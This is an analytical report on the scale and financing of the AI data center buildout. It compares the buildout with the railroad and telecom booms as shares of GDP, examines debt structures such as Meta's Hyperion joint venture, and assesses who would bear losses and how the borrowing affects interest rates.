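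Delays have so far had little effect on spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because of the late deliveries, which is less than 1% of what the four largest spenders plan to spend that year. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Spending can hold up even though Patrizio reports that up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 could be late, because companies pay for part of a campus long before it opens and can sometimes install the chips elsewhere.

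Electricity is a more serious limit, and companies that avoid the grid run into other problems. Oracle plans to power a data center in New Mexico with on-site fuel cells, but the gas pipeline to supply the site is behind schedule and Oracle is still applying for an air permit. In Wisconsin, it is working with regulators to connect another site to the grid. Oracle says that neither project threatens its forecasts for the year ending May 2027, partly because large sites open in stages.

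Equipment shortages delay data centers, but they also make parts more expensive. Soto and colleagues describe memory chips as an increasingly tight constraint and say that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type. TrendForce expects higher component costs to raise the average price of a rack in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Companies could therefore spend 3.6% of GDP and still finish far fewer than 183 GW. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether capex rises while construction starts level off.

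The effect of local opposition is harder to measure. Data centers became an issue in the 2026 US elections, and they compete with other users for water, land and power. A project that one town rejects may move to another, so the capacity of rejected projects overstates the national loss. But moving takes time, and a developer that has to join a new grid queue after 2028 will probably not finish by 2032.

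Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate already assumes that developers will never complete 43% of the current pipeline, compared with the roughly one third of planned data centers they have abandoned in the past. Cancellations would have to exceed 43% to lower his figure.

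## Is the comparison with the railroads and the dotcom boom sound?

AI investment has already overtaken the telecom boom as a share of GDP, so that part of SBI Mutual Fund's comparison holds even if the forecast is much too high. The railroad comparison is weaker. Over 2025 and 2026, AI spending will probably average a smaller share of GDP than railroad construction did during its boom. Much of AI's projected lead also comes from counting chips as part of a data center but not trains as part of a railroad.

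### How the historical figures changed

In his October interview with Brookings, Van Nieuwerburgh compared AI with five earlier booms. According to Xu's transcript, he put railroads at about 2.2% of GDP a year, highways and telecom at about 1.1% each, canals at 0.66% and electrification at 0.5%. His March draft had quite different figures for some of these booms. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026), published in October, has a third set of figures, in which AI ranks second to railroads.

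| Boom | Van Nieuwerburgh, March | Van Nieuwerburgh, September and October | Slok and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 2.3% (1865–1890) |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) | 1.1% (1996–2003) |
| Highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | about 1.1% (1950s) | 1.1% (1956–1973) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | about 0.5% | 0.5% (1905–1920) |
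| Canals | not given | about 0.66% | 0.8% (1838–1841) |
| AI | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.63% (2025–2032) | 1.9% (2022–2029) |

Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad figure hardly changed, but his telecom figure rose by more than a third between March and September. It covered the same years both times, so he must have changed either the data or what he counted. His electrification figure fell by about half and his highway figure by about a third. Telecom was the smallest of his four booms in March, but by October it was tied with highways for second place.

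Slok and colleagues' figures for the older booms mostly agree with the later ones, but this is weak confirmation because they list Van Nieuwerburgh's paper among their sources. Their other sources are the Census Bureau, the federal highway and statistics agencies, the economist Melville Ulmer, who reconstructed railroad investment for the National Bureau of Economic Research, and MeasuringWorth, a website that publishes long-run estimates of GDP. The government's annual GDP figures begin in 1929, so a railroad share for the 1870s is one reconstruction divided by another. If the GDP estimates are 10% too low or too high, the 2.24% is wrong by about 0.2 percentage points.

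Van Nieuwerburgh told Klein that he didn't always have the historical estimates on the same basis, that some of the periods are very distant, and that he wasn't aiming for false precision. That caution seems right, but SBI Mutual Fund's readers saw the number without any caveat.

None of the revisions to the older booms' figures would raise one above AI's 3.63%. AI's lead over the railroads grew from 17% in March to 62% in September, mostly because the AI estimate rose. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gave the Brookings projection as $9 trillion, or 3.22% of GDP, without explaining the difference. At 3.22%, AI would still be 44% ahead of the railroads.

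### What the dotcom figure leaves out

Van Nieuwerburgh's 1.10% covers only telecom and fiber networks, so it leaves out the computers and software that ordinary businesses bought in the dotcom years. In the national accounts, business investment in computers, communications equipment and software together came to more than 4% of GDP in 2000. By that measure, the dotcom boom was bigger than the AI boom would be at 3.63%. Bivens, in *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, calls today's technology spending "tame in historical frame", which makes more sense if he is comparing all technology spending rather than only networks.

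But the broad measure isn't a fair comparison for AI either. Companies would have bought many of those computers without a boom, just as they buy office laptops and accounting software today. Epoch AI addresses this by counting only computer spending above the earlier trend, then adding data center construction and networking equipment. For the late 1990s, the same method would probably give a figure well below 4%, though it could easily exceed 1.1%.

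The 1.10% figure is reasonable for comparing two kinds of physical network, and on that basis AI investment is clearly larger as a share of GDP. Telecom companies' spending peaked at roughly $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of GDP. The five hyperscalers' spending reached 1.3% in 2025, though that total includes their foreign data centers and Amazon's warehouses. But the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* cites a projection of close to $600 billion of AI-related investment in the United States alone in 2026, or about 1.9% of GDP.

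### Comparing a forecast with the past

The same $600 billion is a smaller share of GDP than the railroads averaged. The five hyperscalers' worldwide spending would be 2.5% of GDP in 2026, slightly more than the railroads' share, but the average for 2025 and 2026 is still only 1.9%. Whether AI investment averages more than the railroads did therefore depends on spending over the next six years.

If the hyperscalers' totals are a fair guide, spending needs to average about 2.35% of GDP from 2027 to 2032 for the eight-year average to reach 2.24%. That is slightly below its 2026 share. If the lowest estimates of American AI spending are right, at 0.7% of GDP in 2025 and 1.4% in 2026, spending would need to average 2.6% of GDP over the same six years, nearly twice its 2026 share.

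A slump could prevent this, but the historical averages include slumps too. The telecom years run to 2003, well after the boom had ended, and the railroad years include a long depression in the 1870s. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that developers will abandon many projects, but his central case has no comparable collapse in spending. If AI investment reached 3.6% of GDP in 2027, then fell by half and stayed there until 2032, the eight-year average would be about 2.1%, slightly below the railroads' average and still almost double telecom's.

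The comparison also depends on which years are averaged. Slok and colleagues get 1.9% for AI because they average the hyperscalers' spending from 2022, when the boom had hardly begun. If they had started in 2025, with the consensus forecast of roughly 3% a year for 2027 to 2029, they would have got about 2.6%, which would put AI above the railroads on their chart. Neither starting point is wrong, but because the ranking depends on which one is used, the comparison can't support a strong claim about which boom is larger.

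Railroad companies also kept building for much longer. Over the periods Van Nieuwerburgh compares, railroad investment averaging 2.24% of GDP for 21 years adds up to 47% of one year's GDP, while projected AI investment averaging 3.63% for eight years adds up to 29%. AI companies would have to keep investing at the projected rate until 2037 to match the railroads' total.

Adjusting only for inflation gives a very different impression. *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (Henderson, 2026) reported Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $4.3 billion for railroad construction between 1870 and 1890, or about $173 billion in today's dollars. The projected $10.3 trillion for AI is about 60 times as much, mostly because the American economy was so much smaller in the 19th century.

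### Averages and peaks

Railroad construction rose and fell sharply, and Van Nieuwerburgh told Klein that it exceeded 4% of GDP in some years. The 2.24% average is well below that peak. Columbia Business School confused the two when it described his earlier AI average of 2.8% as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak". That figure was above the railroads' average but well below their peak years.

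The AI and railroad booms look much closer in size when their peaks are compared. If the hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 and raise spending by 9% a year, the rate needed to reach the $10.3 trillion total, they will spend about $1.8 trillion in 2032. That would be 4.6% of GDP, slightly above the railroads' peak of more than 4%. The railroad data exclude trains, so the railroads' true peak may well have been as high.

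People also quote much larger peaks, usually without a source. *Financed Like Utilities*, a personal newsletter by vedanjanam, puts the 1880s railroad boom near 6% of GDP. This could conceivably be right for a single year if it includes spending that Van Nieuwerburgh leaves out. It can't be an average for the decade on his definition, because ten years at 6% would add up to 60% of a year's GDP, more than his total for all 21 years.

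A claim of 20% is even harder to believe and is almost certainly wrong. A single year at 20% would account for over two-fifths of all the construction spending in Van Nieuwerburgh's 21 years. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called tripletao asked whether anyone had found a source for the claim.

While looking for the source, tripletao found a College of William & Mary working paper that the investor Tunguz lists as "Railroads & Economic Growth in the Antebellum United States". It puts railroad investment at 2.49% of GDP in the 1830s, 2.51% in the 1840s and 2.93% in the 1850s, and at 4.31% for the period from 1848 to 1854.

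These figures may not measure the same thing as Van Nieuwerburgh's, so they don't show that an earlier railroad boom was at least as large as the one in that paper. Investment "in these and in preceding years" is said to have contributed 4.31% of GDP, which sounds more like an estimate of railroads' effect on the economy than a share of spending. The figure for the 1830s supports this reading, because the United States had fewer than 3,000 miles of track in 1840, and it is hard to see how building so little could have taken 2.5% of GDP for a decade. The estimates are a reason to suspect that 1870–1890 wasn't the only big railroad boom, but they shouldn't replace the 2.24%.

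### Trains and chips

The railroad figure covers construction but leaves out locomotives, carriages and freight cars. EconoTimes reported Van Nieuwerburgh's own warning that the figure may be too low for this reason. The AI figure does include the computers, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus.

Adding the trains probably wouldn't close the gap. For railroad investment to reach 3.63% of GDP, the trains would have to have cost 62% as much as all the track, bridges and stations, and they probably cost less than that.

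Excluding the chips instead would make the AI boom about a third smaller than the railroad boom, though still larger than telecom. The remaining spending, on buildings and power, comes to roughly $4.3 trillion of the $10.3 trillion, or 1.5% of GDP a year. Buildings and power make up about a third of the cost of the finished campuses, and probably nearly all of the early spending on campuses that open after 2032.

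Measuring data centers without computers is like measuring railroads without trains, since neither can produce anything without its equipment. The best comparison would include both the computers and the trains, and would probably leave AI ahead by less than 62%.

The estimates also depend on what they count. Van Nieuwerburgh includes the substations that supply a campus but not the factories that make its chips, just as his railroad figure excludes steel mills. Slok and colleagues use all of the hyperscalers' capital spending as a stand-in for AI, including what the companies spend abroad or on other businesses. These choices, along with the choice of years, explain some of the difference between their 1.9% and his 3.63%.

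### Assets that last and assets that don't

All the shares so far measure gross investment, which is everything companies spend on new assets. Net investment subtracts the value assets lose each year as they wear out or become obsolete, so it measures how much the country's stock of equipment grows. AI investment looks smaller by that measure because chips lose value quickly.

Railroad companies could still use track from the 1880s in the 1920s and later, according to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Even locomotives and rolling stock lasted 20 to 40 years, while the chips in a data center last perhaps five.

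The table shows what remains of $100 of spending if track lasts 40 years, data center buildings and power equipment last 30, and computing equipment lasts five. It assumes that each loses value evenly over its life and that nobody replaces the chips.

| | Railroad track | AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| When new | $100 | $100 |
| After 5 years | $88 | $27 |
| After 10 years | $75 | $21 |

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of net investment over each boom. If companies build data centers at an even pace, about $6 trillion of the $10.3 trillion in assets would remain at the end of 2032, equal to about 2.1% of GDP a year. About three-quarters of the railroad spending would remain at the end of 1890, equal to about 1.7% a year. On this measure, AI's lead over the railroads shrinks from 62% to roughly 30%. If construction sped up toward 2032, the chips would be newer and the lead would widen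 for a while, but those chips would soon lose their value too.

AI can also look more important in today's economy when measured against net investment. Boston University economist Kotlikoff (2026) summarized a podcast conversation with Slok in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, reporting that AI is on track to account for more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030.

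Most American investment replaces buildings, vehicles and machines that are wearing out. The rest is only about 5% of GDP, so an industry that spent about 3% of GDP would be spending the equivalent of more than half of that remainder.

However, Slok's projection may divide AI companies' gross spending by the whole country's net investment, which would subtract depreciation from the total but not from AI's part of it. This makes little difference in the first years of a boom, because the chips are new. But by 2030, companies will be replacing chips from 2025, and those replacements shouldn't count as net investment. If depreciation were subtracted from both, AI's share in 2030 would probably be lower than two-thirds.

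Even a lower share would mean the growth of the country's capital stock depended heavily on one industry. Kotlikoff calls this putting many eggs in one basket. The 3.6% figure doesn't measure this dependence because it compares AI investment with the whole economy rather than with everything else companies are building.

### What happened after the earlier booms

Many railroads were in trouble before the crash of 1873. Fortune (2026) describes companies building duplicate lines, often in thinly populated parts of the Midwest that couldn't supply enough passengers or freight. Only about 100 of the country's 350 railroads still paid a dividend in late 1872. Europe had long supplied much of the money for American railroads, but the capital markets changed sharply after 1870, and the banker Jay Cooke struggled to raise more.

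Cooke's bank failed in 1873. More than 100 railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to Tiarsmith. If there were still about 350 companies, more than a quarter failed. Construction later recovered, which is why the average for 1870–1890 is so high despite the crash. A second panic in 1893, just after Van Nieuwerburgh's period ends, bankrupted many more railroads.

The people who paid for the track often didn't profit from it. Mark Higgins, who wrote a history of American finance, told Henderson that most of the capital came from abroad and that several panics wiped out its value. Americans then bought the distressed railroads and made money, "because they knew which were the good ones". The railroads raised productivity for decades, although this didn't help investors who had lost everything in 1873. As the CITP Blog points out, farmers in Iowa could still ship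 grain to Chicago whichever financial group controlled the line. Access to a larger market let them specialize in particular crops and made it worthwhile to buy machinery.

The telecom boom ended in a similar way. WorldCom, one of the largest American telecom companies, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 after an accounting fraud. It was the biggest bankruptcy in US history at the time. Global Crossing, which had built a fiber network around the world, failed the same year with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company bought just over 60% of it for $250 million.

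vedanjanam puts the losses from the telecom bust at some $2 trillion and the share of fiber in use at about 3%. The $2 trillion must consist largely of falls in share prices, because 1.10% of GDP over eight years comes to only about $0.9 trillion of investment. The 3% also exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable that goes in it, so companies had good reason to bury more fiber than they needed.

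Much of that fiber became useful as internet traffic grew. Companies could also send more data through an old strand by replacing the electronics at each end. In 2011, the network company Level 3 agreed to buy Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including debt. That was several times what the business had sold for after its bankruptcy, though Global Crossing had bought other companies since. It was still far less than the original investors had put in.

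Railroad track and optical fiber could remain usable until demand arrived. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) describe heavy investment before any measurable gain in productivity as characteristic of general-purpose technologies, which many industries eventually use. If AI's gains take ten years to arrive, the buildings and grid connections will probably still be useful, and someone may buy them cheaply, as Americans once bought bankrupt railroads. But most of the chips that companies are installing now will be obsolete, and the new owners will have to replace them.

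## Who is lending the money, and who bears the losses?

Bond investors, private credit funds, insurers and banks are lending most of the outside money for the AI buildout. If demand for AI fell sharply, private credit funds and the pension plans that invest in them would probably take the first losses. Estimates of how much banks have lent differ so widely that nobody can yet say how far the losses would spread.

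### Why the companies borrow

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centers almost entirely from the cash their businesses brought in, so conditions in the bond market hardly affected them. In late 2025 their capex began to exceed their operating cash flow, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Capex should exceed cash flow for a full year for the first time in 2026. In January, staff at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote about the move from cash to debt in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026).

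In June, West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Morgan Stanley expected big technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh used the bank's forecast to show who might supply the rest. Lenders would provide about $1.15 trillion: $800 billion from private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market), $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance. Outside shareholders would supply the remaining $350 billion or so.

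Morgan Stanley's forecast of $200 billion in corporate bonds over four years was much too low. Hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026, according to Stefan Hepp in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. They therefore borrowed more in eighteen months than Morgan Stanley expected in four years, though some of the money may have gone to other purposes. This reliance on corporate bonds is fairly good news for lenders, because a bond from Amazon or Microsoft is a claim on the whole company rather than on a single data center.

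### Where the money comes from

Hepp's estimates for 2026 add up to almost $1.1 trillion of debt, about half of it in hyperscalers' own bonds.

| Type of debt | Amount | What repays the lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $520 billion | Everything the company earns |
| Loans to data center projects | $250 billion | Rent from the tenant |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Mostly rent or computing contracts |
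| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Payments on leases and other assets |
| Loans to specialist AI cloud firms | $35 billion | Computing contracts or, if those fail, sales of chips |

The private credit figure is the least certain, because funds don't have to publish most of their loans.

Leases connect the hyperscalers to much of the other debt. A data center developer borrows to build a facility, and a hyperscaler agrees to rent it for years. Lenders treat the lease almost like a corporate bond, because a company with a strong credit rating has promised to pay. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they usually rent computing capacity from a hyperscaler, which can borrow or sign a lease on much better terms.

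S&P Global Ratings counted about $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers had signed but not yet begun. Moody's put hyperscalers' total lease commitments at $970 billion, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. Adding these sums to the debt in the table would count some money twice, because the rent will repay the developers' loans. Some companies also use synthetic leases, which limit the liabilities they have to report, according to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025).

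Banks and funds can pass loans on through securitization, which packages the payments and sells claims on them to investors. A typical mortgage security contains thousands of home loans, so one family's default has little effect on investors. Data center securities, as Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out in a March talk, often depend on a single building with a single tenant. Securitizing such a loan spreads the potential losses among more investors but doesn't make the tenant more likely to pay.

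Loans secured by GPUs are the riskiest type. If the borrower stops paying, the lender takes the GPUs and sells them. But faster chips replace GPUs every two or three years, and Hepp notes that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

Chipmakers have started to guarantee the resale value of their chips. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. The vehicle raised $35 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the debt, Broadcom, which makes them, would cover the difference. The senior lenders could therefore accept an interest rate close to Broadcom's own, while the junior lenders depend on the value of the chips.

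Nvidia has recruited six Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion for its customers' projects, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026). In some cases, Nvidia may support the residual value (what an asset is still worth when its lease or loan ends) for up to 25% of a project.

These guarantees help smaller companies borrow, but a fall in AI demand would weaken them just when lenders needed them most, because it would lower the price of used chips and cut Broadcom's and Nvidia's sales. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed complex securities before the 2008 crisis and couldn't cover the losses.

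Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI developers' computing power.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Hyperion, a 2 GW campus under construction in Louisiana, shows how a hyperscaler can use a data center without owning most of it or reporting the project's debt. Meta owned the whole project until October 2025, when it put the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Funds managed by the private credit firm Blue Owl took 80% of the venture, and Meta kept 20%. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet then borrowed about $27 billion from the bond manager PIMCO and other investors. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta itself.

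Meta kept 20% of its Hyperion data center, though Xu's article says that it sold that share. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the price of the other 80% as $2.5 billion, but according to the companies' announcement, reprinted in Fierce Network's *Investment firm to take 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion data center*, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash and Meta received about $3 billion.

Both could be right. If 80% of the equity cost $2.5 billion, all of it was worth about $3.1 billion. Adding the debt brings the project to about $30 billion, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's total. The $7 billion may include borrowed money, because Blue Owl's funds raised part of their money as debt, according to *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis.

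The same notice gives $27 billion as the cost of developing the campus, not the amount of debt. It lists buildings, power, cooling and network connections but no chips. That fits Van Nieuwerburgh's cost model, in which the buildings and power for 2 GW come to $26 billion. The chips and other IT equipment would cost another $56 billion, and the tenant usually buys them in data centers like this.

Leverage is the share of an asset's value that is financed with debt. It is about 90% for the joint venture, compared with 25% for Meta at the end of 2025, based on the value of equity in Meta's accounts. But if Meta pays for the chips without borrowing against them, the $27 billion is only about a third of the cost of the working data center.

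Morgan Stanley forecasts that equity will pay for about 60% of the industry's investment and debt for 40%. Hyperscalers spend much of their own money on computers, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power equipment, so debt's share is higher for those assets. Van Nieuwerburgh puts it at 70% to 80% in many cases, which makes Hyperion's leverage high even for a project of its kind.

### Why the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet

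Meta owns only a minority of the venture, so it doesn't include the venture's debt in its accounts. It has still made promises that help to repay that debt, but has divided them in a way that keeps them off its balance sheet too.

Lenders wanted a tenant for about 20 years, but Meta wanted to be able to leave sooner. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the compromise as five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. Meta's description, a four-year initial term with options to extend, makes it clearer that Meta hasn't promised to stay for 20 years.

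If Meta leaves, the owners would offer the campus for sale. Under a residual value guarantee, Meta would cover the difference if the price fell below an agreed minimum, though its payment is capped and depends on certain conditions. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation, so it covers all four dates on which Meta could leave early: 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. Despite the cap and conditions, Van Nieuwerburgh expects the guarantee to ensure that the lenders get their money back, provided Meta can pay.

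So Meta will either renew the lease and owe more rent, or leave and guarantee the value of the campus. Under American accounting rules, companies assess each possibility separately. Van Nieuwerburgh told Klein that a company has to record such an obligation only if the chance of having to meet it is at least about 70%. Suppose Meta thinks it has a 50% chance of renewing in 2033. Neither possibility reaches 70%, so Meta records neither, even though one is certain to happen. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum". He also says Meta has followed the rules and committed no fraud.

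Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta will pay for it through higher rent.

He thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it as a fast-growing software company and would pay less for its shares if it looked like an infrastructure business. The benefit wouldn't have to be large, since Meta had about 2.54 billion shares in April, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which makes $5 billion roughly $2 a share. But the deal has attracted so much attention that professional investors almost certainly know about it, and they may already count the debt as Meta's. Meta also benefits from the right to leave after four years, because it can't predict how much computing it will need in 2033.

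### What happens if Hyperion loses value?

At 90% leverage, a 10% fall in the value of the campus wipes out the owners' equity. The next table applies this to $30 billion of assets, without Meta's guarantee, and compares Hyperion with a project at 75% leverage, in the middle of Van Nieuwerburgh's usual range.

| Fall in asset value | At 90% leverage ($27 billion of debt) | At 75% leverage ($22.5 billion of debt) |
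|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion of equity | $7.5 billion of equity |
| 10% | No equity left | $4.5 billion of equity |
| 20% | $3 billion less than the debt | $1.5 billion of equity |
| 30% | $6 billion less than the debt | $1.5 billion less than the debt |

If the campus's value fell 10%, to $27 billion, Blue Owl's funds would lose about $2.4 billion and Meta about $0.6 billion. The lenders would still get all their money back if the owners could sell the campus for that amount.

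A fall in value wouldn't by itself cause a default, because Beignet can pay its lenders as long as Meta pays its rent. According to Xu's summary, the project's income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so income could fall by about 13% and still cover them. The danger is at the end of a lease, when Meta can leave and the owners would have to find a buyer or another tenant for a 2 GW campus.

The debt also shrinks over time. The next table assumes that Beignet repays it in equal annual payments from 2029, as with a mortgage, and that the campus loses value evenly over 30 years.

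| If Meta leaves in | Debt remaining | Estimated value of the campus | Further fall that would wipe out the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24 billion | $26 billion | 8% |
| 2037 | $20 billion | $22 billion | 9% |
| 2041 | $15 billion | $18 billion | 17% |
| 2045 | $8 billion | $14 billion | 40% |

The lenders therefore depend most on the guarantee in 2033 and 2037. If Meta left in either year because AI demand had weakened, other companies would probably have spare data centers too, and the campus could easily sell for much less than the table shows. Meta would bear most of that loss, up to the cap. The bond investors' main risk is therefore whether Meta can pay in the 2030s, with the value of the Louisiana campus second.

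### Are the loans as diversified as they look?

Not all the other projects have a tenant as strong as Meta, and they depend on one another more than their legal separation suggests. A pension fund might own Microsoft shares, a stake in a data center fund and private credit. It may list these as technology, real estate and debt, but all three could lose value if companies needed less computing. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (Hepp, 2026), a working paper, adds that the borrowing can feed on itself. Long-term computing contracts raise companies' valuations, higher valuations let them borrow more, and the borrowing pays for more data centers. If investors began to doubt the contracts, valuations would fall, and companies would borrow and build less.

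Share prices give some support to this concern. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that when the stock market rises or falls by 1%, shares in data center landlords now move by about 1% in the same direction, up from about 0.5% in the past. They have also become as sensitive to non-AI stocks as to AI stocks, so they offer less protection than investors might expect from property.

The landlords have few tenants, and those tenants rely on a small group of AI developers for much of their growth. Hyperscalers also own many data centers, so if demand weakened, they could move work into their own buildings and let leases expire. Landlords and their lenders could then lose a lot of income even if AI use fell only slightly.

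In a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Slok (2026) argued that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are safer lenders than banks, because pensioners, unlike bank depositors, can't withdraw their money overnight. A pension fund that has to make payments in 20 years can hold a 20-year data center loan through a slump. Slok's employer, Apollo, earns money by arranging such loans. The argument is still sound for buildings with reliable tenants, but it is weaker for short-lived chips.

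Bivens also thinks the financing is less fragile than it was in the housing bubble. Conditions in the property market support his view for now. Van Nieuwerburgh said in March that data center vacancies were at a record low, rents were at a record high, and developers knew who the tenant would be before they built. Some railroads, by contrast, built lines where there was little to carry. Still, a signed lease shows only that a hyperscaler expects to need the building.

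Klein, who used to work in banking, compared Hyperion with the structured investment vehicles that banks kept off their balance sheets before 2008. Van Nieuwerburgh saw a resemblance but also a major difference. Those vehicles funded long-term mortgage securities with short-term loans and collapsed when lenders refused to renew them, whereas Hyperion's debt lasts as long as its planned leases.

Many projects lack that protection. Hepp finds that loans to data center projects mature much sooner than hyperscalers' bonds, so developers will have to refinance, possibly when lenders are nervous. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that Arun, a researcher, became less concerned about large amounts of debt falling due together after deals such as Hyperion. He still saw problems in the industry's dependence on a few companies and in GPUs that lose value faster than their leases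 run down.

### Who would bear the losses?

In Hepp's scenario of investors losing confidence in AI, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, but lenders permanently lose only $60 billion to $140 billion. Shareholders bear most of the losses because a company can lose half its market value and still pay its debts. He presents the scenario as an illustration and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

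Losses of that size would equal 6% to 13% of all the debt he counts. But hyperscalers would probably keep paying their own bonds. If all the losses fell on the other $545 billion, they would equal 11% to 26% of it, which would seriously hurt the funds holding the riskiest loans.

Those funds are mostly private credit funds and others that specialize in AI infrastructure. Their investors include pension plans and university endowments, so some of the losses would eventually reach workers and retirees who never chose to invest in data centers. Insurers owned by private equity firms would lose money too. Banks tend to hold the safer, senior loans, which borrowers repay first.

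Private loans rarely change hands, so the losses might emerge slowly. Hepp expects a series of failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations instead of a sudden panic. That would give lenders more time to absorb the damage but make its extent harder for outsiders to see.

### How much have banks lent?

Van Nieuwerburgh is less sure that banks would escape losses. He told Klein that investors and banks had put about $1.4 trillion into debt for structures like these, and that banks held $700 billion to $800 billion of it. He described the count as preliminary.

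Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for banks alone is larger than the $545 billion that Hepp finds in everything except hyperscalers' bonds. Either they are counting different things or one of them is badly wrong. Van Nieuwerburgh may include loans that banks have promised but not paid out, and Hepp may have missed loans that nobody has to disclose. Hepp concludes that losses would fall mainly outside the banking system, but the gap makes this less certain because his conclusion depends on knowing who holds the debt.

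Banks have little room for losses. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their leverage at about 90%, the same as Hyperion's, compared with about 50% for private credit. Banks also lend to private credit funds, so they could lose money on a data center they didn't finance directly.

Even his higher figure doesn't necessarily imply a banking crisis. A 10% loss on $750 billion would be $75 billion. American banks together have roughly $2.5 trillion of equity, so they could absorb that, particularly as foreign banks would probably bear some of the loss. A few heavily exposed banks could still get into trouble, but the total doesn't show whether such banks exist.

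Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that it would be "premature" to conclude that the sector poses the kind of systemic risk seen in past credit booms. By September he was emphasizing "meaningful downside risk" if expectations changed, though he added that financial distress was not necessarily imminent. He called the financing "freaking complicated" in a briefing with reporters, according to Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026).

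In the Brookings podcast, he asked whether a bust would look like 2001, when technology shares crashed but banks stayed healthy, or like 2008, when damaged banks cut lending across the economy. He said nobody could measure which was more likely. He wants regulators to collect the same information on every major project: who owns it, who has lent to it, who has signed the lease and who has guaranteed its value. The accounting standards board could also change the rules that let Meta leave out both of its possible obligations.

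The Wharton economist Gomes (2026) makes a similar case in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*. He thinks predicting another financial crisis is unwarranted, but argues that the Federal Reserve has spent the years since 2008 studying banks, housing and mortgages and knows much less about private lending. He says the Fed needs to find out where the debt is and how losses would spread if AI revenue disappointed or chips became obsolete sooner than lenders expected.

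## Does AI borrowing raise interest rates, and could higher rates stop the building?

AI borrowing probably pushes up long-term interest rates a little, but inflation, expected rate increases by the Federal Reserve and government borrowing explain more of the rise in long-term rates in 2026. Higher rates alone are unlikely to stop the hyperscalers from building. Higher rates are more dangerous for developers that have borrowed most of a project's cost and will need a new loan within a few years.

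According to IANS, SBI Mutual Fund warned that AI borrowing is putting pressure on bond yields and that financing costs could make the spending hard to sustain. The first claim could be true without the second, because companies could borrow enough to raise yields and still pay the interest easily.

### How AI borrowing can raise yields

The yield on US government bonds, called Treasuries, is the starting point for most other long-term US interest rates, and it depends partly on how much interest-rate risk investors have to hold. If yields rise by one percentage point, a new 10-year bond loses roughly 8% of its value and a new 30-year bond about 15%. A company that sells 30-year bonds therefore adds about twice as much risk to the market as one that sells the same amount of 10-year bonds. Investors call this risk duration and often express it as the amount of 10-year bonds that would carry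 the same risk.

A February 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, describes three ways AI companies add to duration supply.

The simplest way AI companies could raise interest rates is by selling long-term bonds. Wall Street estimates at the time centered on $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. Because many of these bonds run for decades, they could carry as much risk as $360 billion of 10-year bonds, or about an eighth of the risk that Treasury borrowing adds. By June, Ramaswamy put the share at roughly 15%.

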